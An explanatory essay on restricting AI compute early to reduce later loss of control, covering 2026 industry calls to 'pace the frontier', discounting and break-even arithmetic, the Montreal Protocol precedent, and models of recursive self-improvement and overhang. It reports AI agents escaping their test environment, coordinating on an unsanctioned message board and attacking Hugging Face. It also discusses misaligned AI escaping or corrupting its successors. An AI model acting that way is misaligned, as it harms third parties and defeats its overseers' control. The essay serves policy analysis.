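# Restricting AI resources early to prevent a later loss of control: the trade-off between present costs and delayed benefits

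## What would be restricted, and what it would prevent

Restricting AI resources means limiting the chips, electricity or money used to develop artificial intelligence, or the speed at which developers turn these into more capable models. People who favour such limits accept that useful inventions will arrive later. In return, they hope to lower the chance that AI systems will permanently escape human control some years on. Like flood defences, the limits guard against a harm that may never come. Campaigners suggested a pause in AI development as early as 2023. In the summer of 2026, the companies that build the most capable models took up the idea of slowing down.

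### The calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of these companies published an open letter to the US government, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,386 later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wanted governments to have this option but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason was that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is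 under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed a security incident. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not know until a week afterwards. METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had let in, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board.

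Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). "Pacing" can mean many things. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios and policy plans, offers a usable definition: moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction.

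Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay of his, argued that companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons for the timing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which made him worry about what a stronger group of agents with the same faults could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the danger.

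Amodei's plan has three parts. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some coordination between competitors raises legal problems. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Model training would continue throughout. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI-led AI research, and still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

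*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk endorsed the September essay and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection concerns who should control a slowdown and leaves open whether one would make anyone safer.

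### Compute and its three uses

Most of these limits would restrict compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Much of the money spent on AI also goes to compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

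A developer can use a chip to serve customers, by running a finished model to answer their requests; to do capability research, which makes models more capable; or to do safety research, which lowers the chance that a model causes harm or escapes control. Capability research includes much more than training the model that the company eventually sells. Before that final run, developers test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that this earlier work takes most of the research budget. A limit on the size of the final run alone would therefore leave most capability research unrestricted.

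Safety research gets little compute by comparison. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported Anthropic's own estimate that safety research took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. One week at one company is weak evidence, but few such figures exist. Anthropic has proposed that frontier developers measure and publish them, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

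A restriction need not leave any chips idle, because capability research, safety research and serving customers compete for the same ones. In a hypothetical example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capability research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without pacing and 20 percent with it, while serving customers takes 51 percent under the paced plan. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan shows that giving more compute to safety research delays new capabilities if that compute comes from capability research, but not if it comes from serving customers.

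These restrictions depend on being able to tell the uses apart. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary between capability research and other work is too fuzzy for an exact classification, and that companies would have reason to relabel their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave real capability research uncounted. They say the simplest robust rule would be to count everything a company does, but they reject it partly because it would leave no compute free for improving safety.

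*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to restrict than data or algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, and one person's use of them doesn't prevent anyone else's. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, and regulators can count them and the operations they perform. Training a frontier model often takes thousands of chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide because it draws so much power. Even outsiders can estimate how much compute developers use, as the research group Epoch AI does in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, which expresses it as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. A handful of firms also dominate several steps in making chips, so a rule would need to cover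 only a few companies.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in compute limits. As algorithms improve, the same capability requires less compute, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. Some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little compute, and any limit gives people a reason to evade it. Badly designed controls could also invade privacy or concentrate power in whoever runs them.

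### The outcome to prevent

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Advocates of early restriction consider this irreversible, unlike a serious accident such as the one at Hugging Face, where people found out what had happened and changed the systems that had allowed it.

The route to it that alarmed the letter's signatories is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more of the research, like a larger and faster staff, and help produce still better models. This loop has begun, though people are still involved. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent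 in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Whether progress accelerates sharply depends on several constraints, including compute. The automated researchers and their experiments run on chips, so a limit on compute could slow both.

Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the AI research, they lose the opportunity and expertise to notice faults. A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could then corrupt the development of its successors, or escape and spread through computer networks, where it would be hard to contain. They say the most extreme outcomes include human extinction. They also give reasons for doubt. AI may surpass people in narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would leave time to respond, and it may speed up safety research as well.

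### Danger over time

Arguments about speed need a measure of danger per unit of time. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, such as a month, if it has not happened already. If the rate is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99^12, or about 0.886. The chance of catastrophe within the year is therefore about 11 percent. It is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. Over five years, the same monthly rate gives about 45 percent.

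Cumulative hazard, usually written H, is the running total of the hazard rate. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), even if the rate changes from month to month. Twelve months at a rate of 0.01 per month give H = 0.12, so the chance is again about 11 percent.

If slower development stretches a dangerous phase from one year to two and the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 percent a month, the total risk rises from 11 to about 21 percent. If the monthly risk falls to half a percent, the total returns to 11 percent. Under these assumptions, slower development lowers the total risk only if it cuts the monthly risk by more than half.

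That arithmetic applies to state risk, the danger that builds up with time spent in a given condition, such as having a dangerous model in use. Step risk is the danger incurred by each advance to a more capable model, however fast or slow the advance. Someone walking across a frozen lake faces both. The cold does more harm the longer they are on the ice, which is a reason to hurry, but the ice may also break at any step, whatever their pace. Walking more slowly reduces that second risk only if they use the time to test the ice ahead, and testing prolongs their exposure to the cold.

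In Gan's model, taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level already reached. The model can't be used to estimate the size of the danger, because Gan assumes it from the start, setting the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75 percent in one version and 25 percent in another.

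The remaining factor is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits get less weight than present ones. At 3 percent a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about 74 percent of the same benefit today, and one fifty years away for about 23 percent. Delaying a benefit by one year lowers its present value by about 3 percent. A higher rate therefore weakens the case for restriction, both by giving less weight to preventing a distant disaster and by increasing the share of a benefit's value lost with each year of delay.

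### Four premises

The case for restricting AI resources early needs four premises. A person can accept some of them and reject the others.

1. Restriction costs something now. A modest example is already available: OpenAI paused some frontier training in 2026 and said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The larger cost is in benefits that come late. Chan and colleagues think a rapid acceleration could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and whoever prevents the acceleration gives that up.

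2. The cost is temporary. A cure that arrives two years late still arrives, and later generations have it either way. For people who die in the meantime the loss is final; Amodei mentions that his own father died of a disease only a few years before a cure came. The premise also needs the restriction to end or ease. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with poorly designed powers could use them to slow every developer except a favourite.

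3. Restriction lowers a later risk. This is an empirical claim about what people do with the time, and Amodei's belief that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger is a forecast. It would turn out wrong if the work stalled, or if developers beyond the reach of the limit took the same steps with less care.

4. What restriction prevents is permanent. Without this premise, a delay and a disaster are two costs to set against each other in the ordinary way. Amodei's botnet would be a catastrophe by most standards, with damage that he puts at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, yet people might clean it up and rebuild. The special weight that advocates give to loss of control depends on there being no rebuilding afterwards, and the Hugging Face incident, which people did bring to an end, cannot establish that.

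## Why the cost comes first and the benefit later

A limit on AI development imposes costs from the day it takes effect. The catastrophe it is meant to prevent may be decades away, and might never happen even without the limit. To compare the costs with the later benefit, economists convert both to present value using a discount rate. This gives a rule for how much a restriction must improve safety to justify its costs.

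### A break-even rule

Assume that people have the same welfare every year, and count one year of it as 1. Welfare here means how well people's lives go rather than how much money they have, because extra money helps people less when they are already rich. At a discount rate r, a year of welfare t years ahead has a present value of e^(−rt). An endless series of such years, starting now, has a total present value of 1/r, which is about 33 years of welfare at a rate of 3 percent.

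A restriction takes away a fraction c of each year's welfare for τ years. The present value of that loss is c(1 − e^(−rτ))/r.

A permanent catastrophe in year T would destroy all welfare from then on, which has a present value of e^(−rT)/r. If the restriction lowers the chance of the catastrophe by Δp, the expected gain is Δp × e^(−rT)/r.

The restriction pays when the gain exceeds the loss. The 1/r appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

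Δp > c(1 − e^(−rτ))e^(rT)

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a restriction that lowers welfare by 2 percent for five years loses the equivalent of about 34 days of present welfare. At the same rate, all the welfare that a catastrophe in year 20 would eliminate is worth about 18 years. The restriction therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.51 percentage points. This threshold is 0.12 points at a discount rate of 1 percent and 2.4 points at 7 percent.

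These figures follow from the assumptions and do not measure how dangerous AI is. Δp is how much a slowdown would change the chance of losing control, which is easy to confuse with the chance itself. Someone who puts that chance at 25 percent but thinks a slowdown would not change it has a Δp of zero, and should oppose even a slowdown that would do little harm.

The term e^(rT) raises the threshold as the catastrophe gets further away. If the catastrophe would come in year 50 instead of year 20, the threshold at 7 percent rises from 2.4 points to about 20. If it would come in year 5, the threshold at 3 percent falls from 0.51 points to 0.32. People who fear a loss of control within a few years can therefore favour a restriction even at a fairly high discount rate, while people worried about a danger to their great-grandchildren would need a lower rate to favour one.

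Growth offsets discounting. If welfare rises by a steady g percent a year, r − g replaces r, because the future that the catastrophe would destroy is richer than the present. As r − g approaches zero, so does the threshold, so almost any reduction in risk justifies almost any temporary loss. This assumes that the future has no end.

### Three kinds of cost

Two percent of welfare for five years is a small yearly loss. Opponents of restriction are usually concerned about a larger loss from delaying a technology that could transform people's lives.

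Suppose advanced AI would immediately double everyone's welfare, and a restriction postpones the doubling by five years. During those years people have half the welfare they would otherwise have, so c is 50 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the threshold rises from 0.51 points to about 12.7. The threshold would be about 25 points if the doubling did not also make the future being protected twice as valuable.

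Losing a gain permanently is worse still. If the restriction means that the doubling never happens, then at a 3 percent discount rate it is worthwhile only if it removes a chance of catastrophe of at least 91 percent. Even a small loss matters much more when it is permanent. Giving up 2 percent of welfare forever, instead of for five years, raises the minimum risk reduction needed to justify the restriction from 0.51 percentage points to 3.6, assuming that the restriction removes the danger entirely.

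| Discount rate | 2 percent of welfare lost for five years | Doubling of welfare postponed by five years | Doubling of welfare lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.12 | 3.0 | 61 |
| 3 percent | 0.51 | 12.7 | 91 |
| 7 percent | 2.4 | 60 | never pays |

*Reduction in the chance of a permanent catastrophe in year 20, in percentage points, at which a restriction breaks even. The last column assumes that the restriction removes the danger entirely.*

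Two people can agree about the discount rate and the danger but still disagree about a restriction because they have different costs in mind. It is also tempting to mix assumptions from different views of AI. The beliefs that make loss of control plausible, especially that AI will soon outdo people at most kinds of work, also imply that a restriction would postpone large gains. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology can use the first column but probably sees little danger to prevent, while someone who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to fear it but must also meet a higher threshold to justify a restriction.

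The assumption that the doubling happens at once is extreme, since new inventions take time to reach people, and it favours opponents of the restriction. If the doubling would arrive in year 10 without a restriction and in year 15 with one, the threshold at a 3 percent discount rate drops from 12.7 points to 9.4. But if each advance speeds up the next, a five-year restriction might delay the doubling by more than five years.

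A delayed cure should be counted both as a postponed benefit for most people and as a permanent loss for those who die waiting.

### Whether the benefits can wait

Advocates of restriction often say that nearly all of AI's benefits will still be available later. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) defends this claim at length in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. He proposes indefinite caps on the compute that goes into any one model and on the speed at which it runs. He sets the limit roughly at GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which took about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.

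The first part of Aguirre's argument is that AI below the line can supply most of what people want. Society had barely begun to use models of GPT-4's generation, and better algorithms would keep improving them without more compute. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought existing models could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Specialised systems also need far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Developers could combine such systems with a general model of limited ability, in arrangements that people can inspect.

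The other part concerns benefits that only superhuman AI could bring. Aguirre accepts that some of what its builders hope for, such as cures for disease, the reversal of ageing and fusion power, would be good to have, and he asks whether getting it sooner is worth the risk. Nanotechnology, mind uploading and redesigned organisms bring dangers of their own, and he thinks society would handle them badly if they arrived suddenly, so delaying them is partly a benefit. He argues that superhuman advice and coordination would amount to AI systems telling people what to do. In his view, whatever is still worth having can come once people know how to build it safely, and "almost everyone" will live to enjoy it.

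Under the break-even rule, much depends on the first part. If "nearly all" means nine tenths, and AI below the line delivers that share of the doubling on time while the last tenth comes five years late, the threshold at 3 percent falls from 12.7 points to about 1.3. But Aguirre estimates neither the share nor the delay. He concedes that many of the inventions would come "likely more slowly" without superhuman AI, and an opponent would count a delay of a few years as the cost.

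Aguirre's later proposal, Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, sets the line higher, at an initial compute cap of 10^27 operations, about a hundred times the figure he gave for GPT-4. A higher cap gives up fewer benefits and presumably prevents less danger, so anyone describing what people can have "below the line" needs to specify the line. Nobody can check Webb's forecast now, because developers did not stop at GPT-4 to see how much they could do with it.

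A harder problem for the claim is how the restriction would end. In 2023 Aguirre wanted society to wait until superhuman AI was safe, and preferably proven safe. No one knows whether such a proof is possible. If it isn't, and governments insist on one, the gain is lost permanently rather than postponed, and the threshold in the example rises from 12.7 points to 91. The later proposal uses the caps to gain time and lets people decide afterwards whether to build general AI that they can control. It also states that the caps will become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper. A limit could therefore last too long for its critics or fail too soon for its advocates, and a rule that takes τ as given accounts for neither possibility.

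Critics can also point to dangers that AI might have reduced. If pandemics, wars and other causes together carry a 0.1 percent chance of permanent catastrophe each year, and advanced AI would have removed that risk, a five-year delay adds about 0.5 percentage points of risk. That cancels the entire safety gain of a restriction that only just broke even in the first example. The 0.1 percent is invented, and AI might increase such dangers instead, as Aguirre expects with biological weapons. Still, anyone who calls the benefits "only postponed" is assuming that civilisation will survive the delay.

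So the claim is plausible for many benefits and for most people now alive, provided the restriction is short and does end. It gives little support to an indefinite restriction.

### Why success is hard to see

Even a restriction that works well may leave no evidence that it worked. If a restriction cuts the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 5 percent, people will probably see no catastrophe, but they would have had a 90 percent chance of seeing none without it.

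If no loss of control occurs, even a careful observer learns almost nothing about whether the restriction helped. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the restriction halves the danger or does nothing should raise the probability that it helps from 50 percent to about 51. Meanwhile, the costs show up in company accounts and delayed products. Voters have little reason to reward a politician for preventing a disaster they never saw.

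To estimate the benefit of prevention, researchers have to compare what happened with a model of what would have happened without it. They have done this in unusual detail for the ozone layer.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so its loss harms people, animals and plants. Chemists warned of the problem in 1974, and scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs and related chemicals, and they tightened it several times from 1990 on.

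Manufacturers had to give up chemicals that worked and redesign the products that relied on them years before anyone could detect a benefit in the atmosphere. Some of the costs continue. In November 2026, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, member countries agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries comply, although part of this money is for limiting global warming.

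The ozone layer has been far slower to recover. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), an international review, emissions fell steeply from the late 1980s, but the chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere began to decline only around 2000 because the chemicals last so long. One common CFC survives for more than a century. Ozone is projected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic, which is 79 years after the Montreal Protocol was signed. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a benefit 79 years away is worth less than 10 percent of the same benefit today.

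Judging the treaty by the recovery dates understates its benefit, however, because most of that benefit is damage it prevented. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which these chemicals were never regulated and their production grew by 3 percent a year. In this "world avoided", 17 percent of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing within five years. By 2060 the radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes. In this simulation, the treaty was already preventing serious damage by 2020, decades before the ozone layer will have recovered.

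The size of the benefit depends on what is assumed to have happened without the treaty. NOAA's review calls uncontrolled growth of 3 to 3.5 percent a year an "extreme scenario". It is hard to believe that governments would have let two thirds of the ozone disappear. A comparison with a treaty signed ten or twenty years later would better measure the value of acting early, and would probably show a smaller benefit.

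Without such models, the public would have trouble telling that the treaty works. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed the larger hole to unusual weather, and one of the scientists involved estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger still if chemical levels had been what they were in 2000. *NASA Confirms* (Cassella, 2026) reports that chlorine from these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere had by then fallen by about a third. Anyone who judged the treaty by the size of the hole in those two years would have concluded that it was failing.

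The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can accept an early cost for a benefit that comes decades later and few people will notice. It has three weaknesses as a precedent for restricting AI.

Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer. They had seen the hole before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, they could test the chemistry in a laboratory, and they could track the chemicals in the air each year. Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control over AI. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face reveal faults in particular systems, but researchers can't infer from them how often such faults would end in an irreversible disaster, or how much a limit on compute would reduce that chance. They have no measurement like atmospheric chlorine from which to estimate Δp. Forecasting the effect of a restriction was difficult even for ozone. Stolarski, who worked on the "world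 avoided" simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that the treaty had worked better than expected.

Substitutes also kept the loss of welfare small. According to NOAA's review, the controls themselves stimulated the development of replacement chemicals, so people went on using refrigerators. Some of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to restrict those as well in 2016. In the case of AI, the substitutes would be Aguirre's specialised and limited systems. If they can do most of what people want from more capable models, a restriction resembles the small yearly loss in the break-even rule. Otherwise, it resembles the postponed doubling, with a threshold up to 25 times as high.

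Governments could also correct their mistakes in protecting the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol exempted chemicals used as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape into the air. NOAA's review estimates that ending these emissions could return chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere to their 1980 level almost four years sooner. When monitoring stations detected unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, investigators traced at least half of them to their source region, and the emissions then fell substantially. Each error delayed the ozone layer's recovery. A similar error in a limit on AI, such as an exemption for research that turned out to be dangerous, might leave no one able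 to correct it.

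## How an early limit changes growth that feeds on itself

The break-even rule treats the year of the catastrophe as fixed, but a restriction can also delay dangerous systems. The length of the delay depends on when the restriction applies and what it restricts.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of the best AI systems. A common model of recursive self-improvement makes the speed of progress depend on the level already reached:

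dA/dt = kA^(1+β)

The left side is the rate at which A rises. The factor k covers the other research inputs, such as chips and staff, and β is the strength of the feedback.

If β is zero, A grows exponentially from A₀ to A₀e^(kt) after t years. Every doubling takes the same amount of time, and A becomes very large but never infinite. If β is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

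If β is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which β = 1. AI researchers double the speed of computers, which doubles their own working speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the process finishes after four years.

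To find the finishing date in general, divide both sides of the equation by A^(1+β) and integrate over time:

(A₀^(−β) − A^(−β))/β = kt

As A goes to infinity, A^(−β) goes to zero, which leaves:

t* = 1/(βkA₀^β)

With A₀ = 1, β = 0.5 and k = 0.4 a year, the finishing date is five years away. A reaches 4 after two and a half years, 25 after four years and 100 after four and a half.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation must have stopped being accurate by the finishing date, probably after a period of very fast progress. A large finite goal gives almost the same date, because A reaches 10,000 about 18 days before the five years are up.

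### Halving the speed of research

Developers reach the finish when k, summed over time, adds up to a fixed total. In the example that total is 2, which takes five years with k at 0.4. Suppose a restriction halves k for a period d. This leaves developers short by kd/2, and they need a further d/2 to make that up once k returns to its full value. Halving k for one year therefore delays the finish by six months, whether the restriction comes in the first year or the last. The same holds for exponential growth towards a fixed goal.

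So acting early has no automatic advantage, and it delays more of the benefits. A slowdown in the first year makes every later level of capability arrive six months late, including the useful ones. At the end of year 4, A would be about 11, instead of the 25 that developers would reach if they waited until the fifth year to slow down.

An early start does leave room for a longer restriction. If the strongest limit governments can enforce halves k, starting it one year before the finish gains at most one more year, however long it lasts, so a longer delay requires an earlier start. Gloor (2023) argues similarly in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* that better algorithms would keep improving AI even under a perfect cap on compute, so developers could not stay just short of the danger indefinitely.

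### Pausing use and freezing growth

The halving result assumes that k would otherwise be constant. But developers keep adding chips, so early and late limits have very different effects.

Suppose developers' research capacity, the amount of research they can do in a year, starts at one unit a year and doubles every year. Suppose also that reaching some dangerous capability takes all the research they would do in the next five years, which is (2^5 − 1)/ln 2, or about 44.7 units. They would do 3 percent of this research in the first year and 52 percent in the last.

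One possible restriction stops all this research for a year while the chips keep arriving. If the pause comes in the first year, developers lose about 1.4 units of research. By the time they would have finished without the pause, they can do 32 units of research a year, so they make up the loss in about 16 days. The same pause in the last year removes 23 units and delays the finish by about seven months.

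Another restriction freezes capacity for a year but lets research continue. Capacity then doubles yearly again from where it stood. A freeze in the first year hardly reduces the research done that year, but it leaves developers with half the capacity they would have had at every later date, and they finish about 11.6 months late. A freeze in the last year delays them by about 4.6 months.

| One-year restriction | Delay if capacity doubles every year | Delay if capacity grows 3.3-fold every year |
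|---|---|---|
| Pause use in the first year | 16 days | 2 days |
| Pause use in the last year | 7.0 months | 5.3 months |
| Freeze growth in the first year | 11.6 months | just under 12 months |
| Freeze growth in the last year | 4.6 months | 7.5 months |

*Illustrative arithmetic for a goal five years away. The figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.*

The faster growth rate in the table is for the world's AI chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes this estimate from Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that new capacity was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Research capacity may not grow as fast as the number of chips, since it also depends on staff and on how companies divide their compute.

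An early limit works mainly by slowing the growth of computing capacity. For it to have a lasting effect, a government would have to slow the building of data centres or the production of chips. Forbidding developers to use the few chips they have would achieve little. Later, when there are many more chips, stopping their use matters far more. Even then, freezing the number of chips can be about as effective as pausing their use if capacity is growing fast, because many more chips would otherwise be added during the pause.

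### Overhang

A common objection to restricting AI is that progress would jump once the restriction ended. Pausing the use of chips while factories keep making them does create this potential for rapid progress, called overhang. In the example with yearly doubling, developers normally need twelve months for the last stretch of research. After a year's pause, they have twice the capacity and need only seven months. A pause in the first year also speeds up the research that follows, but less sharply, so five years of research takes a little over four.

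The figures for a freeze assume that capacity resumes growing from the level at which it stopped. If developers could obtain at once all the capacity they had missed, a freeze in the first year would delay the finish by about five days instead of 11.6 months, and a freeze in the last year would delay it by about 2.5 months instead of 4.6. The advantage of freezing growth early therefore depends almost entirely on developers not recovering the growth they lost.

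*Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only under two conditions. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit. At one extreme they catch up completely, and at the other they resume at the old rate. The post places the actual outcome between the two.

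To judge how far developers could catch up, the post suggests imagining that someone had trained a model with GPT-4's compute in 2018. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and developers could recover quickly by spending more. If it would have been much worse, they would first need experience with smaller models. Catching up is also harder because delayed products bring in less revenue and investment, which leaves less money for a sudden expansion, and because weaker AI tools help less with research. History probably offers no good comparison, according to the post, so the dispute rests mostly on reasoning of this kind.

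Policymakers can partly choose how a limit ends. It might end abruptly because the law expires, a court strikes it down or a rival country's breakthrough alarms the government. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, which would let developers use their spare capacity in steps rather than all at once. Restrictions that raise the price of compute avoid most of this problem because developers don't accumulate chips they can't afford.

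Gloor answers the objection differently, by distinguishing two phases of spending. In the current phase, developers can enlarge their training runs quickly by spending more. In the second phase, the leading developer will already be spending as much as it is willing to, and compute will grow mainly because chips get cheaper. Faster progress now would make later progress more gradual only if transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes the world) arrives in the second phase. If it arrives in the first, developers will have ample room to increase their training compute suddenly, whether or not anyone restricts them.

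Gloor made this argument in 2023, and companies are still in the first phase. Anthropic's spending on compute, for example, has been growing about fourfold a year. But the argument shows only that a restriction would add little to a danger that exists anyway. The jump would still be dangerous, and the argument gets weaker as spending approaches its limit.

### Whether a cap can rule out runaway growth

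A permanent cap on compute lowers k, or at least stops it from rising, but does not change β. In the five-year example, permanently halving k moves the finishing date to ten years from now. If β were zero or negative, there would be no finishing date for any fixed k. Whether a cap can prevent runaway growth therefore depends on how strongly AI progress feeds on itself when resources are fixed.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves a general version of this. In its model, capability grows no faster than the product of a service rate, which depends on the available power, data bandwidth and memory bandwidth, and a function Φ, which describes how growth depends on the capability already reached. A cap on power or bandwidth limits the service rate. Capability then cannot become infinite in finite time if the integral of 1/Φ from the present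 level to infinity is infinite. This condition holds whenever Φ rises at most in proportion to capability, which corresponds to β ≤ 0. If feedback through better algorithms is stronger than that, runaway growth is possible even with fixed resources.

The guarantee rules out infinite capability but allows exponential growth, which could reach a dangerous level just as surely. The proof for power caps also assumes that the capability developers can gain per bit of information processed has a fixed maximum. If better algorithms could keep raising that maximum without limit, a cap on power would no longer guarantee anything.

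Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether progress would accelerate by itself if compute and human staff stopped growing. They multiply three effects: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much those improvements raise capability, and how much a gain in capability adds to research effort. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that progress would accelerate only if a one-point gain raised research effort by at least 15 percent.

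The researchers estimate that the actual effect is about 9 percent. They compared a gain of 16 points on the index since February 2025 with a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. They think fourfold is probably too high, which would make the true effect even smaller. On these figures, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, so a freeze on compute would slow progress.

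That conclusion is fragile because the calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while the paper also lists an estimate of ten times. With the higher figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. The researchers also expect that AI's effect on research is increasing, so a cap that would stop an acceleration today might not stop one later.

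The effect of an early limit depends largely on whether the extra research labour from better AI can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if labour cannot easily replace compute, a fixed amount of research compute prevents an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The only exception is a case they consider implausible, in which a constant number of human researchers could have caused the explosion without AI.

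They tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, by comparing how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed with relative prices. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one replaces the other, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of compute holds research back. Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour replaces compute easily. When they accounted for experiments having to grow as the best models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

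Neither result deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

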